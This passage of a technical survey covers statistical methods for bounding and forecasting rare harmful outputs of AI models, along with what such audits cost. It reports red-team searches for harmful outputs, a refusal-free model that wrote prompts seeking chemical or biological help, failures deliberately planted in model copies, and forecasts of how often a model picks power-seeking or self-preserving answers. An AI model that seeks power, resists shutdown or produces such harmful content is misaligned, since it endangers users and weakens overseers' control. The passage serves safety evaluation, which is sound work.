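Böhme tested the estimates on six programs with AFL, a fuzzer (a tool that generates test inputs automatically). AFL learns from earlier inputs, so its draws are not independent, but the estimates' errors shrank as the tests got longer. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) treats this learning as the main problem. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during the test, so an estimate based on earlier inputs can be too low for the next one.

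A search can also distort the count of types seen once. Suppose a program finds five new types of failure, then tries 20 variations of each successful prompt. Most variations fail in the same way, so every type has now appeared more than once and the estimate drops to zero, though just as many types remain undiscovered. Even a correct estimate would apply to the search's next input rather than a customer's.

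*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides an upper bound on the chance of a new failure type that stays valid no matter when the tester stops. The method uses bets like those in sequential tests, with a gambler who wins when an output shows no new type. Early outputs reveal many new types and would ruin a gambler who started at once, so the method divides the money among gamblers who start at different times.

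They tried it on 4,961 recorded sessions of AI coding agents, with failures sorted into 538 types. Showing that the chance of a new type was below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. The chance started at about 15%, so many of those sessions passed before it fell below 10%. As with the earlier bets, showing that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 would take at least about 3,000 outputs, even if none showed a new type.

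The method lets testers favour some tasks, but only if they know how much more often they draw each task than users would. They rarely know this when a search invents its own prompts. Li, Hays and colleagues also warn that the bound does not account for severity, so the remaining probability could be that of a catastrophic failure.

### Planted failures

A failed search alone shows only that one procedure with one budget found nothing. To use it as evidence about the model, the auditor needs to know how often the same procedure finds existing failures. Kaur recommends testing the procedure on a positive control, a reference model known to have the problem, and observes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests find the problem in them.

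For an image generator, the auditor could train altered copies that each fail in a particular way, then give them to searchers who don't know what to look for. Suppose the searchers find the planted failure in 18 of 20 copies, which gives an estimated detection rate of 90% with a lower 95% limit of 72%. If people confirm every find, a search will almost never produce a confirmed failure in a model without one, so q₀ is close to zero. A failed search of the real model then multiplies the odds that it contains a failure of this kind by about 0.1, or by 0.28 at the lower limit. A probability of 50% before the search would fall to 9%, or to 22% at the lower limit.

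To connect this to a failure rate, the auditor has to plant failures of known frequency in copies of the model. Suppose each altered copy fails once in 10,000 outputs under the prompt distribution. A random test needs about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of finding a failure in such a copy. A search that detects 95% of the copies with 2,000 outputs each would be equally good evidence with a fifteenth as many outputs. But showing that the detection rate is at least 95% takes 59 altered copies with no misses, by the same calculation as for a random test that finds no failures, and the 59 searches would use 118,000 outputs. This extra testing is worthwhile if the auditor can reuse the result for many models on which the search works equally well.

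Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones. A copy that fails on every beach scene is easy to detect, while a natural failure might require a rare combination of person, place and style, and even then appear on only one seed in 50. The planted set should therefore include both easy and hard failures, with a separate detection rate for each. Those rates still don't measure how well the search finds kinds of failure that nobody thought to plant, whereas a random test covers every kind that the judge can recognise.

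## Can a small test forecast failures at the scale of deployment?

A random test that finds no failures in 1,000 outputs gives the same upper bound whether or not the model came close to failing. Extrapolation tries to take into account how close it came. The tester measures each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces the failure, then looks at how steeply the highest values rise and extends that trend to far more prompts than anyone could test. Nearly all of this work is on language models, because a tester can often calculate the probability of a particular answer without waiting for it to appear.

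### Fitting a line to the ten worst prompts

Jones and colleagues want to know the worst elicitation probability among n future prompts. They estimate it as the value that one prompt in n exceeds, in five steps:

1. Draw a test set of prompts, say 1,000, from the distribution expected in use, and measure each prompt's elicitation probability p_i.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ_i = −ln(−ln p_i), which rises with p_i but has no upper or lower limit.
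3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 counts as roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, the second as 2 in 1,000, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score above ψ.
5. Set S to 1/n, solve for the score, ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert it back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

A straight line on this scale means that ln p shrinks by the same factor every time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻³. The exponent has halved, and the line keeps halving it:

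| One prompt in | Has an elicitation probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | test |
| 10,000 | 3% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 18% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 42% | forecast |

Sampling one output from each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly turn up no failures, yet the forecast is that a service receiving a million prompts will get one that produces a failure almost half the time.

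The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the Gumbel type, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of S falls in a straight line. They don't prove this, but expect it by analogy with training, where a language model's error falls predictably as computation increases.

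### How accurate were the forecasts?

For each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, a version of Claude tuned not to refuse wrote 100,000 prompts asking for help. The team forecast how Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their two base models would respond. In most tests, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would produce one fixed sentence of instructions, or a key word in it. The baseline method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

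| Quantity forecast | Test prompts | Forecast for | Typical error, line | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 prompts | 47-fold | 235-fold |
| Share of prompts above a set elicitation probability | 100 to 1,000 | about 100,000 prompts | 6-fold | 4,500-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one output per prompt | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 prompts | 19-fold | 330-fold |

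The errors are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted to factors. The typical error was 47-fold, but individual errors varied widely. The paper reports that 72% of forecasts of the worst probability were within a factor of ten. If that share and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Larger test sets improved the line's forecasts much more than the bell curve's.

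Testing for a fixed sentence is a poor way to measure harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers per prompt and counted those that contained the key word. Forecasts of the highest probability among up to 10,000 prompts were typically within a factor of 1.5. Using the highest value in the test set as the forecast was off by a factor of 3. These probabilities were much higher than those for fixed sentences, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale.

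They also tried the method on behaviour nobody was trying to provoke. They forecast how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to a multiple-choice question when given 100,000 different sets of instructions for an assistant. The method's forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. When the team combined answers to ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

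### Better measurements of each prompt

Angell and colleagues used their importance-sampling method to estimate the probability that a model would give any answer a judge would label harmful, rather than relying on fixed sentences. Ordinary sampling supported these estimates. For a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B answered each wording 100 times. At least one answer was harmful for 11% of the original wordings and for 61% of the paraphrases with the highest estimates.

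They then split 7,725 paraphrases of 309 harmful requests at random, 30% for testing and 70% to play the part of future prompts. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n future prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n.

For example, if 5 of the roughly 2,317 test prompts exceed 10%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts also will is about 88%. The predictions matched the results on the other 70% of prompts well at several thresholds.

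This task is easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The formula uses the observed distribution without fitting a tail, so it assigns zero probability to any value above the highest in the test. The future prompts were also new only in their wording. Each request had 25 paraphrases, and the split was random, so there was about a 4% chance that at least one of the 309 requests would be missing from the test set. The result supports forecasts for new phrasings of known requests, but doesn't show whether they would work for new requests.

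### Why a tail model needs fewer samples

Suppose a classifier gives each image a nudity score, and any score above a threshold counts as a failure. Counting failures uses only whether each image crossed the threshold. But if the scores follow a bell curve, even the harmless images help the auditor estimate the curve's centre and width, and then calculate how much of the curve lies above the threshold.

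Ahn, Juneja and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions*, worked out how many samples this saves. Plain counting needs a number of samples proportional to 1/p. For a bell curve of known width, the number grows only with log(1/p), and if the width is also unknown, with the square of log(1/p). The table gives the samples needed for a 10% margin with 95% confidence. The plain-counting column uses the usual binomial formula, which gives about 384/p. The two bell-curve columns use Ahn and colleagues' formulas.

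| Failure rate | Plain counting | Bell curve, width known | Bell curve, width unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 384,000 | 7,800 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 384 million | 18,000 | 187,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 384 billion | 29,000 | 418,000 |

The bell-curve formulas are approximate for rare events and somewhat conservative, but the difference in growth is clear. Making the failure a million times rarer multiplies the plain count by a million and the figure in the last column by only nine.

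The forecast relies on an assumed curve for information the test doesn't provide, and the assumption has to hold far beyond the observed scores. Ahn and colleagues give an example with a sample mean of 10 and a variance of 2. Under a bell curve, the chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million. For the same data, the chance is about 1,000 times higher under a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard heavy-tailed choice in extreme value theory.

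Estimating the tail's shape from the data loses much of the reduction in samples. Even when the samples really came from a generalized Pareto distribution, a common fitting method needed more of them than plain counting did for probabilities of about one in a million or higher. In another experiment, the true tail only approximately followed that distribution, and the estimate of a probability near one in a million was still not within 10% of the true value after more than a billion samples. Ahn and colleagues conclude that plain counting may be preferable in this range.

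Their experiments undermine the idea that extreme value theory makes any small sample sufficient. The experiments don't refute the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, who assume a lighter tail and are satisfied with the right order of magnitude.

### Where forecasts go wrong

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the line-fitting method on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that the response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven language models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a line based on 250 prompts was too low by a factor of about 60 for the next 2,050, an extrapolation of less than tenfold.

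They trace such errors to chance, a curved tail and kinds of prompt missing from the test set. Chance tends to make the forecast too high. On a logarithmic average, the chance that a new score will be at least as high as the highest of 1,000 is about 1 in 1,800, but the method plots that highest score at 1 in 1,000, which makes the line too steep. Jones and colleagues had noticed a slight overestimate that grew with the length of the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum show that other plotting positions can remove this bias, but not the scatter around it.

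If the tail is curved, a straight-line forecast can be too high or too low. In the example with halving exponents, a bell curve through the same two test values gives 22% for the worst of a million prompts, while the line gives 42%. If the tail is heavier than the line, the forecast is too low, which is the more dangerous mistake. An auditor can look for curvature by fitting the line to 1,000 of 10,000 tested prompts and checking it against the other 9,000.

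That check can't reveal a kind of prompt that doesn't appear among the 10,000. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers a separate fault and fails half the time. A test set of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. The ten highest scores would then all come from ordinary prompts, and the line might fit them perfectly and predict a worst elicitation probability of one in a million. Among 100,000 prompts in real use, about ten would trigger the fault and fail half the time. A random test of 1,000 outputs would probably miss the fault too, but its upper bound of 3 in 1,000 would still be correct.

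Jones and colleagues also assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and did not study what happens when that distribution changes. For example, a forecast based on earlier prompts to Grok could not have accounted for the surge in requests to undress people after X added one-click editing.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large training set into a small part and a large part, forecast the worst scores of the large part from the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. The training only pushes risk scores down, to keep the model from becoming more predictable by becoming worse. In a game where a language model must not reveal a password, this cut the squared forecast error on new tasks by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version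 typically cut it by a factor of about three. A developer could use this method, but an outside auditor has to test the model as it is. The training also needs examples of the rare prompts, so it offers little protection against a fault that nobody has seen.

### Time to the first unsafe output

A less ambitious forecast can come with a guarantee. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) predicts T, the number of outputs a prompt will produce up to and including its first unsafe one. If each output independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, T averages 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that it will be 105 or less, so a 90% lower bound for this prompt is 106.

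For most prompts, testing stops before the first failure, so T, the number of outputs sampled up to that failure, is never observed. Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, and they use survival analysis to handle such incomplete records. Davidov and colleagues combine survival analysis with conformal prediction, which corrects the predictions of any model using data that the model was not trained on. They train a model to predict a lower bound on T from the text of a prompt, sample outputs for a separate set of calibration prompts, and adjust the bounds until no more than an estimated 10% of these prompts fail before reaching them.

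The tester has to decide how far to test each calibration prompt before seeing any of its outputs. If the model predicts at least 200 safe outputs, stopping after 50 clean ones can't confirm the prediction. The method therefore tests a prompt either up to its predicted value (or a fixed cap) or not at all, and gives the tested prompts extra weight to represent the ones left out. To keep these weights small on average within a budget, the probability of testing a prompt should be proportional to

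1/√(number of outputs its test would take),

up to a maximum of 1. A prompt that takes 100 times as many outputs gets tested a tenth as often.

The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the share of new prompts that last at least as long as their bound is no lower than

1 − α − √( (2γ² + 5) · ln(1/δ) / N ),

where α is the permitted share of misses, N is the number of calibration prompts and γ is the largest possible weight. With α = 10%, δ = 5% and about 20,000 calibration prompts, the guaranteed share is 87% if every prompt gets a full test (γ = 1). It falls to 72% if the cap on outputs per prompt is ten times the average budget (γ = 10). The formula doesn't require the predictive model to be accurate or a prompt's successive outputs to be independent, although the prompts themselves must be independent draws from one distribution.

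Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having the small language model Llama 3.2 1B complete 99,442 sentence beginnings from RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier labelled about 30 million completions as toxic or non-toxic. The method's bounds held close to the intended 90% of the time at every budget, and larger budgets gave higher, more useful bounds. The uncalibrated predictions were too cautious. A simpler scheme, which set the length of each test at random without regard to the prompt, gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

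The 90% is an average over all prompts and may not hold for the prompts with the highest bounds, so a service can't select those prompts and assume that 90% of them will last as long as predicted. It is also a loose standard for rare failures. If one prompt in 20 failed immediately and the rest never failed, a bound of 100 safe outputs for every prompt would still meet the 90% standard. An auditor who cares about the worst prompt in 1,000 would need a much smaller α, and many more calibration prompts to make the guarantee meaningful.

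### Would this work for images?

No one appears to have published a test of any of these forecasts on an image generator. Schwarzer and Niekum also applied line-fitting to a simple simulated agent that must reach a goal while avoiding traps, which to their knowledge was the first use of the method outside language models.

The main obstacle is measuring the elicitation probabilities. An image generator that starts from noise doesn't output the probability that a prompt will produce a nude figure, so the auditor has to estimate it by generating many images from each prompt. Testing 1,000 prompts with 100 images each takes 100,000 images. A prompt with no failures in its 100 images has no usable score, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Fitting the line requires ten prompts that have each failed at least once, so the method can't forecast failures for a model that has shown none. Jones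 and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping prompts that are unlikely to reach the top ten.

Sampling noise can also create a trend where there is none. If all 1,000 prompts had the same elicitation probability of 1%, about three would still show five or more failures in 100 images, and the ten highest would all show at least four. A line through those ten would wrongly predict that a larger deployment contains even worse prompts.

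A classifier's nudity score could replace the yes-or-no label and give every prompt a value. The forecast would then depend on how the classifier behaves at scores higher than any in the test, where its mistakes may be as common as real failures.

Davidov and colleagues' method has fewer obstacles because it needs only prompts, outputs and a judge. Most of its cost comes from training the predictive model. They sampled 500 completions for each of about 50,000 training prompts, and doing the same with an image generator would take about 25 million images.

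## What does a test cost in compute and money?

The cost of a test is

C = n · (g + j) + h · r + F,

where n is the number of outputs, g the price of generating one and j the price of having software judge it. People review h of the outputs at a price of r each. F covers the fixed costs, such as tooling, the collection of prompts and, for importance sampling, the work of learning a proposal distribution.

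### Prices in late 2026

Companies that sell access to an image generator through an API, an interface for other programs, charge by the token or by the image. In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed both versions of GPT-Image-2.6 at $30 per million tokens of image output. The number of tokens depends on the image's size and quality. An example in OpenAI's *image generation* uses 824 tokens and costs 2.5 cents. Grida's *GPT Image 2.5*, a guide that quotes OpenAI's calculator, gives prices for the previous version. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists image prices by resolution, also from late November. The video price and the batch prices, which apply to jobs that can wait, come from Google's price list for developers as of August.

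| Model | Output | Price | Batch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5, medium quality | 1024 × 1024 image | 1.3 cents | – |
| GPT Image 2.5, high quality | 1024 × 1024 image | 5.3 cents | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 1024 × 1024 image | 3.4 cents | 1.7 cents |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 1024 × 1024 image | 6.7 cents | 3.4 cents |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image | 4096 × 4096 image | 24 cents | 12 cents |
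| Gemini Omni Flash | One second of 720p video | 10 cents | – |

A language model that accepts images can act as the judge. Google Cloud charges $0.25 per million input tokens and $1.50 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. If we assume that the image and instructions take 1,500 tokens and the answer takes 50, judging one image costs 0.045 cents.

The remaining figures are all assumptions:

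- An H100 graphics processor rents for $2.50 an hour.
- An open model takes ten seconds per image on it, from 50 steps of 0.2 seconds.
- The processor, with its share of the server and cooling, draws one kilowatt.
- A reviewer costs $18 an hour and checks an image in ten seconds, which makes 5 cents per image.

The costs below change in proportion to these numbers, so a reader with a real quote can rescale them.

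### From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million

The next table gives the cost of a test that finds no failures, at 95% confidence. The API column uses Gemini 3.1 Flash Image at 6.7 cents per image. The API and GPU columns include the cost of the automatic judge. The last column covers only human review, so the auditor has to add the cost of generating the images.

| Limit on the failure rate | Clean images | Paid API | Rented GPU (assumed) | Human review of every image (assumed) |
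|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $202 | $22 | $150 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $2,020 | $222 | $1,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | $20,200 | $2,220 | $15,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | $202,000 | $22,200 | $150,000 |

An auditor usually can't choose between the first two prices. Renting a processor is an option only if the developer has released the model for download. Otherwise, the auditor has to pay the price the model's owner charges.

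Fixed costs matter most in the top rows of the table. Writing the rule, building the test and checking the judge might take an engineer about a week, at an assumed $5,000. That is by far the largest item at 1 in 1,000 and still the largest at 1 in 10,000. At 1 in 100,000, API charges and full human review each exceed $5,000, but the GPU bill passes that amount only somewhere between that row and the last. At any scale, human review of every image would cost about seven times as much as making and judging the images on a rented GPU.

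Having people review only the flagged images costs very little by comparison. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of three million acceptable images, people have to review about 3,000 of those images, which costs $150.

Prompts can cost more than everything else. The table excludes their cost, which is roughly right for prompts from usage logs or templates. Prompts that people write and check were assumed earlier to cost $2 each, so using a new one for every image would add about $6,000 to the first row and $6 million to the last. Reusing each prompt for several images lowers this cost but increases the number of images needed. With ten images per prompt and a correlation of 0.3, the test would need up to 3.7 times as many images.

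### Hours and kilowatt-hours

On a rented GPU, the test in the last row would take 2,995,731 × 10 seconds, or about 8,320 GPU-hours. Sixty-four GPUs would finish it in about five and a half days. At one kilowatt each, they would use about 8,320 kilowatt-hours, or 2.8 watt-hours per image. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $832, about 4% of the rental price, and the rental price normally includes electricity. GPU-hours and energy can't be calculated for the API column, because a price per image doesn't show how long the provider's processors ran.

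An API's response time also limits testing. In Moda's *GPT Image 2 vs GPT Image 2.5 Flare vs 2.5 Sunburst*, a vendor's comparison on 12 prompts, the Flare version of GPT Image 2.5 took 16 to 66 seconds per image. These times include any queueing, so they are a poor measure of computation. Requesting one image at a time would take 13 to 55 hours for 2,995 images and 1.5 to 6 years for three million. A large test therefore needs hundreds of requests running at once, which the provider's rate limits may not allow.

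Safety filters affect both what a test costs and how its trials are counted. Google Cloud charges only for requests that return a success code. When OpenAI's filters block an image request, the service returns an error, which may include the broad category and whether the prompt or the finished image caused the block. In a test of the filtered service, a blocked request counts as a trial without a failure because the user received nothing. If an auditor drops blocked requests and tries other prompts until the planned number of images arrives, the test measures the failure rate among delivered images, which is higher. A separate record of blocks on finished images is useful because it suggests how often only the filter prevents a failure.

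### What lowers the cost, and what it risks

Google's batch price for Gemini 3.1 Flash Image is half the standard price and would save about $100,000 on the test in the last row. The auditor gets the results later and can stop the test only between batches, so batch pricing suits a design with a few planned looks at the data. The model is nominally the same, but the provider may group the images differently on its processors, and the effect of this on the failure rate is unknown.

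Cutting the number of denoising steps reduces computation almost in proportion. At 16 steps instead of 50, the GPU rental for the last row falls from $20,800 to about $6,700. But the test then measures the failure rate of the 16-step system, and the two classifiers that Ziv and Sharif used gave conflicting results on whether that cut raises the rate. If the service runs at 16 steps, the test should also use 16.

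Some models are designed to generate images in few steps. Chen and colleagues list official defaults of four steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and one for SDXL Turbo. At the assumed 0.2 seconds per step, three million four-step images would take 666 GPU-hours and cost about $1,660, slightly more than the $1,350 for judging them. With a one-step model, judging the images would cost more than generating them.

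Lowering the resolution or quality setting carries the same risk as using fewer steps. A 512-pixel image from Gemini 3.1 Flash Image costs 4.5 cents instead of 6.7, but a figure in the background may be too small for the judge to recognise. Price is not a reliable guide to which settings matter. GPT-Image-2.6 has a "complexity" setting that controls how much the model plans before drawing. Changing it has no separate fee but can change the picture, so the auditor has to keep it constant along with the other settings.

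Automatic judging saves the most on human labour. At the assumed prices, human judges cost about 110 times as much per image as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Prices also vary widely between automatic judges. OpenAI charges 100 times as much per token for GPT-6 Astra as for GPT-6 Luna, so with the same assumed token counts, Astra costs 1.75 cents per image and Luna 0.0175 cents. A judge that reasons at length before answering costs more, because providers bill the reasoning as output.

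The cheapest judge doesn't always make the cheapest test. A judge that misses failures forces the auditor to test more images, so the cost to compare is

(g + j) / Se,

where Se is the judge's sensitivity. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite catches 60% of failures and Astra catches 90% (both numbers invented for the example). With images at 6.7 cents from the API, a limit of 1 in a million costs about $337,000 with the cheap judge and $281,000 with the expensive one. On a rented GPU, where each image costs only 0.7 cents, the order reverses, at $37,000 and $81,000. The more an output costs to make, the more it is worth paying to judge it well.

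An auditor who stores a model's outputs can judge them again without paying to regenerate them. If the auditor adds a category to the rule or obtains a better judge, relabelling three million images costs about $1,350, while generating them again costs 15 to 150 times as much. Stored images may also be the only evidence left about a closed model. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 on 23 October 2026, so outsiders can no longer generate images with it. However, an auditor might wrongly treat old images as evidence about a new version.

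Resampling stored outputs saves money in research on testing methods. Kim and colleagues stored 16, 40 or 32 answers per question, depending on the model, and drew from these pools each time they simulated a test. With nine templates of about 100,000 questions each, the three models would have produced up to 79 million answers in total. The roughly 29 million from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite would cost around $3,900 at Google's listed price, assuming 150 tokens per question and 300 per answer. An auditor can use such a pool to compare sampling plans before paying for a real test, but can't use it to find new failures.

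### When does a more efficient method pay for itself?

Suppose a method needs 20 times fewer outputs than ordinary sampling but costs F to set up. It saves 19/20 of the ordinary test's running cost, so it breaks even when the ordinary test would need

n = F / (0.95 · (g + j))

outputs. With an assumed set-up cost of $10,000 for staff time, n is about 156,000 images at the API price and 1.4 million on a rented GPU. Below those sizes, it is cheaper to generate more images.

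This leaves out the outputs needed to learn where failures occur, and it applies only to tests that measure the rate. Measuring a failure rate p to within 20% takes about 96/p ordinary outputs. The efficient method takes 4.8/p, plus about 5/p to find the first five failures by ordinary sampling. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the costs are:

| | Ordinary sampling | Efficient method, with set-up |
|---|---|---|
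| Images | 960,000 | 98,000 |
| Paid API | $64,800 | $16,600 |
| Rented GPU (assumed) | $7,100 | $10,700 |

The method removes the same number of images from both tests, but it lowers the total cost for a closed model and raises it for an open one. It saves money only when failures are rarer than about 1 in 1,700 through the API or 1 in 16,000 on the GPU.

A factor of 20 is also optimistic for images. Kim and colleagues report a median factor of 1.6 for four votes per question, including the cost of learning. With that factor and the same $10,000 set-up, the break-even rates become 1 in 4,100 and 1 in 38,000. The auditor could spread the set-up cost over several models, but each model would probably need its own proposal distribution, so only the tooling would carry over easily.

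Chen and colleagues' search of Stable Diffusion 1.5 used 11 million images, which would cost about $736,000 at 6.7 cents each. Generating them on rented processors would cost about $7,600, assuming this small model takes one second per image. The judge, Qwen2-VL-72B, is a much larger model than the generator and may well cost more to run. Because generation and judging can run at the same time, as Chen and colleagues note, the slower of the two sets the length of the search, but the total cost still includes both.

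### Video and long agent runs

The rule of three gives the number of trials needed, regardless of what each one costs. The table below compares the costs of four kinds of trial, excluding judging and fixed costs. The text and agent prices are based on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-priced language model that costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.

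| One trial | Price | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | Lowest limit $10,000 can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer (assumed 100 tokens in, 500 out) | $0.0052 | $16 | $15,600 | 1 in 640,000 |
| Image, 1024 × 1024 | $0.067 | $201 | $201,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Video clip (assumed 8 seconds) | $0.80 | $2,400 | $2.4 million | 1 in 4,200 |
| Agent run (assumed one hour) | $1.54 | $4,600 | $4.6 million | 1 in 2,200 |

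An eight-second clip costs 12 times as much as an image. Its frames, about 200 of them, all show the same scene, so the clip counts as only one output. A judge that looks at a few frames is cheaper than one that watches the whole clip and may miss a failure that lasts half a second. A person needs at least eight seconds to watch the clip at normal speed.

The price of an agent run depends on how much the model reads. The example assumes that a run reads two million tokens, because the model rereads its earlier work at every step. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million tokens for text stored from previous steps, so if stored text makes up 90% of the reading, that part costs $0.18. Reading and storing the other 200,000 tokens costs $0.50, and writing 50,000 tokens costs another $0.50. An hour in a small virtual computer, at $0.12 per 20 minutes, adds $0.36. With GPT-6 Astra, the same run would cost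 about $7, and establishing a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 would cost $21,000.

Human review would cost far more than either. If an expert paid $60 an hour needs half an hour to read the record of each run (both figures are assumptions), reviewing 2,995 runs costs about $90,000, roughly 20 times the cost of running them with Sol. Automatic judging is therefore hard to avoid, though the judge can more easily miss an agent's failure because it may be a single command among thousands.

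Early stopping saves more money when trials are expensive. For a model that fails once in 10,000 trials, Wald's sequential test uses about 2,090 fewer trials on average than the comparable fixed test, which saves $140 on images and $3,200 on agent runs with Sol. An auditor might also save money by storing a run at its halfway point and restarting from there many times. But the restarted runs share their first half, so they are correlated like images from one prompt. A failure that depends on an unusual first half will appear in nearly all of them or in none.

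## How should an audit budget be divided?

The best way to divide an audit budget depends on the decision the audit will inform. Suppose a company's illustration app generates a million images a month. The company wants to switch to a newer image model, which it can use only through an API at 6.7 cents per image, and it gives an auditor $20,000 to test the model first. The auditor counts an image as a failure if it contains graphic gore that the prompt didn't ask for. The company and its results are invented, but the unit prices come from the previous section.

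### From the decision to the numbers

The tolerable failure rate for a release is the number of failures the company can accept divided by the number of outputs. If the model produces 1 million images a month and staff can handle 1,000 complaints about gore, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Pictures for children's stories make up 1% of use, or 10,000 images a month, and the company will accept only one gory picture among them, so their limit is 1 in 10,000. The company holds the chance of passing a bad model to 5% because that error harms users. It tolerates a higher chance of rejecting a good model, which only delays the switch.

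A company choosing between two new models needs to decide the smallest difference in failure rates that would change its choice, but it doesn't need to set a tolerable rate. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000 takes about 94,000 images across both models and costs about $6,300. If the models are otherwise equal and their rates are close, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so the company can test fewer images and accept a higher chance of choosing the wrong one.

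Checking a repair is much cheaper when the fault was common. If one kind of prompt failed 2% of the time before the repair, testing about 1,500 new images without finding a failure shows at least a tenfold improvement and costs about $100.

Monitoring costs little because the app has already made the images. Judging all million of them costs about $450 a month. But repeated checks need a much lower false alarm rate than a single test, because a daily check with a 5% rate would raise about 18 false alarms a year.

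### Splitting the prompts into groups

The company has logs of last month's prompts, and a text classifier can sort them into groups, or strata. The auditor tests each group separately and combines the results according to use:

estimated failure rate = Σ W_h · x_h / n_h,

where W_h is the group's share of use and x_h is the number of failures in n_h outputs. For rare failures, the variance is about Σ W_h² · p_h / n_h, where p_h is the group's failure rate. One more output from a group lowers the variance by about W_h² · p_h / n_h² and costs c_h. The money is best spent when an extra dollar lowers the variance equally in every group, which gives

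n_h proportional to W_h · √(p_h / c_h).

This is importance sampling with a few large groups in place of individual prompts. If an image costs the same in every group, the allocation is:

| Group | Share of use | Guessed failure rate | Share × √rate | Share of test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 94% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0094 | 65% |
| Fights, wars and accidents | 5% | 1 in 100 | 0.0050 | 35% |
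| Children's stories | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00003 | 0.2% |

With 37,600 ordinary images and 20,000 violent-themed ones, the margin of error on the overall rate is about 20%. A simple random sample would need about 165,000 images for the same precision and cost $7,300 more.

The guesses needn't be accurate. If the violent-themed group actually fails 4% of the time, this allocation needs only about 12% more images than the ideal one. The allocation also depends on the square root of the cost per image. If the judge can't tell stage blood from gore, and people have to check every violent-themed image, each one costs 11.7 cents instead of 6.7. That group should then get about a quarter fewer images relative to the others.

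The formula assigns almost none of the budget to children's stories, because failures there hardly affect the overall rate. Counting each of those failures as 100 times as bad would raise the group's share of the budget to 18%, but the audit would then estimate average harm, and the company wants to know whether this group meets its own limit. Showing that it does takes about 30,000 images from the group without a failure, however small the group's share of use. A random sample of all prompts would need about three million images to include that many from this group.

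### Many categories at once

The auditor may also have to check for nudity, hate symbols and other failures. The auditor can use the same images for all of them if the judge checks each image for every category, but a good model then has more chances to fail the audit.

Suppose there are nine categories, each with a limit of 1 in 1,000, and the model's true rate in each is 1 in 10,000. In a test of 2,995 images that allows no failures, the model has a 74% chance of passing any one category but only a 7% chance of passing all nine, if failures in different categories are independent. Allowing three failures per category in 7,750 images raises the chance of passing all nine to 93%. With the same limits, the auditor needs 2.6 times as many images to make rejecting a good model unlikely.

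The auditor may instead want to publish nine upper bounds that are all correct at once in 95% of audits. Dividing the 5% error equally among the nine bounds raises the number of clean images needed from 2,995 to about 5,190. The cost rises most when each category needs its own prompts, because the categories can't share images. Nine separate tests of 2,995 images would cost about $1,800, instead of $200 for one shared set.

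### A national standard with numbers

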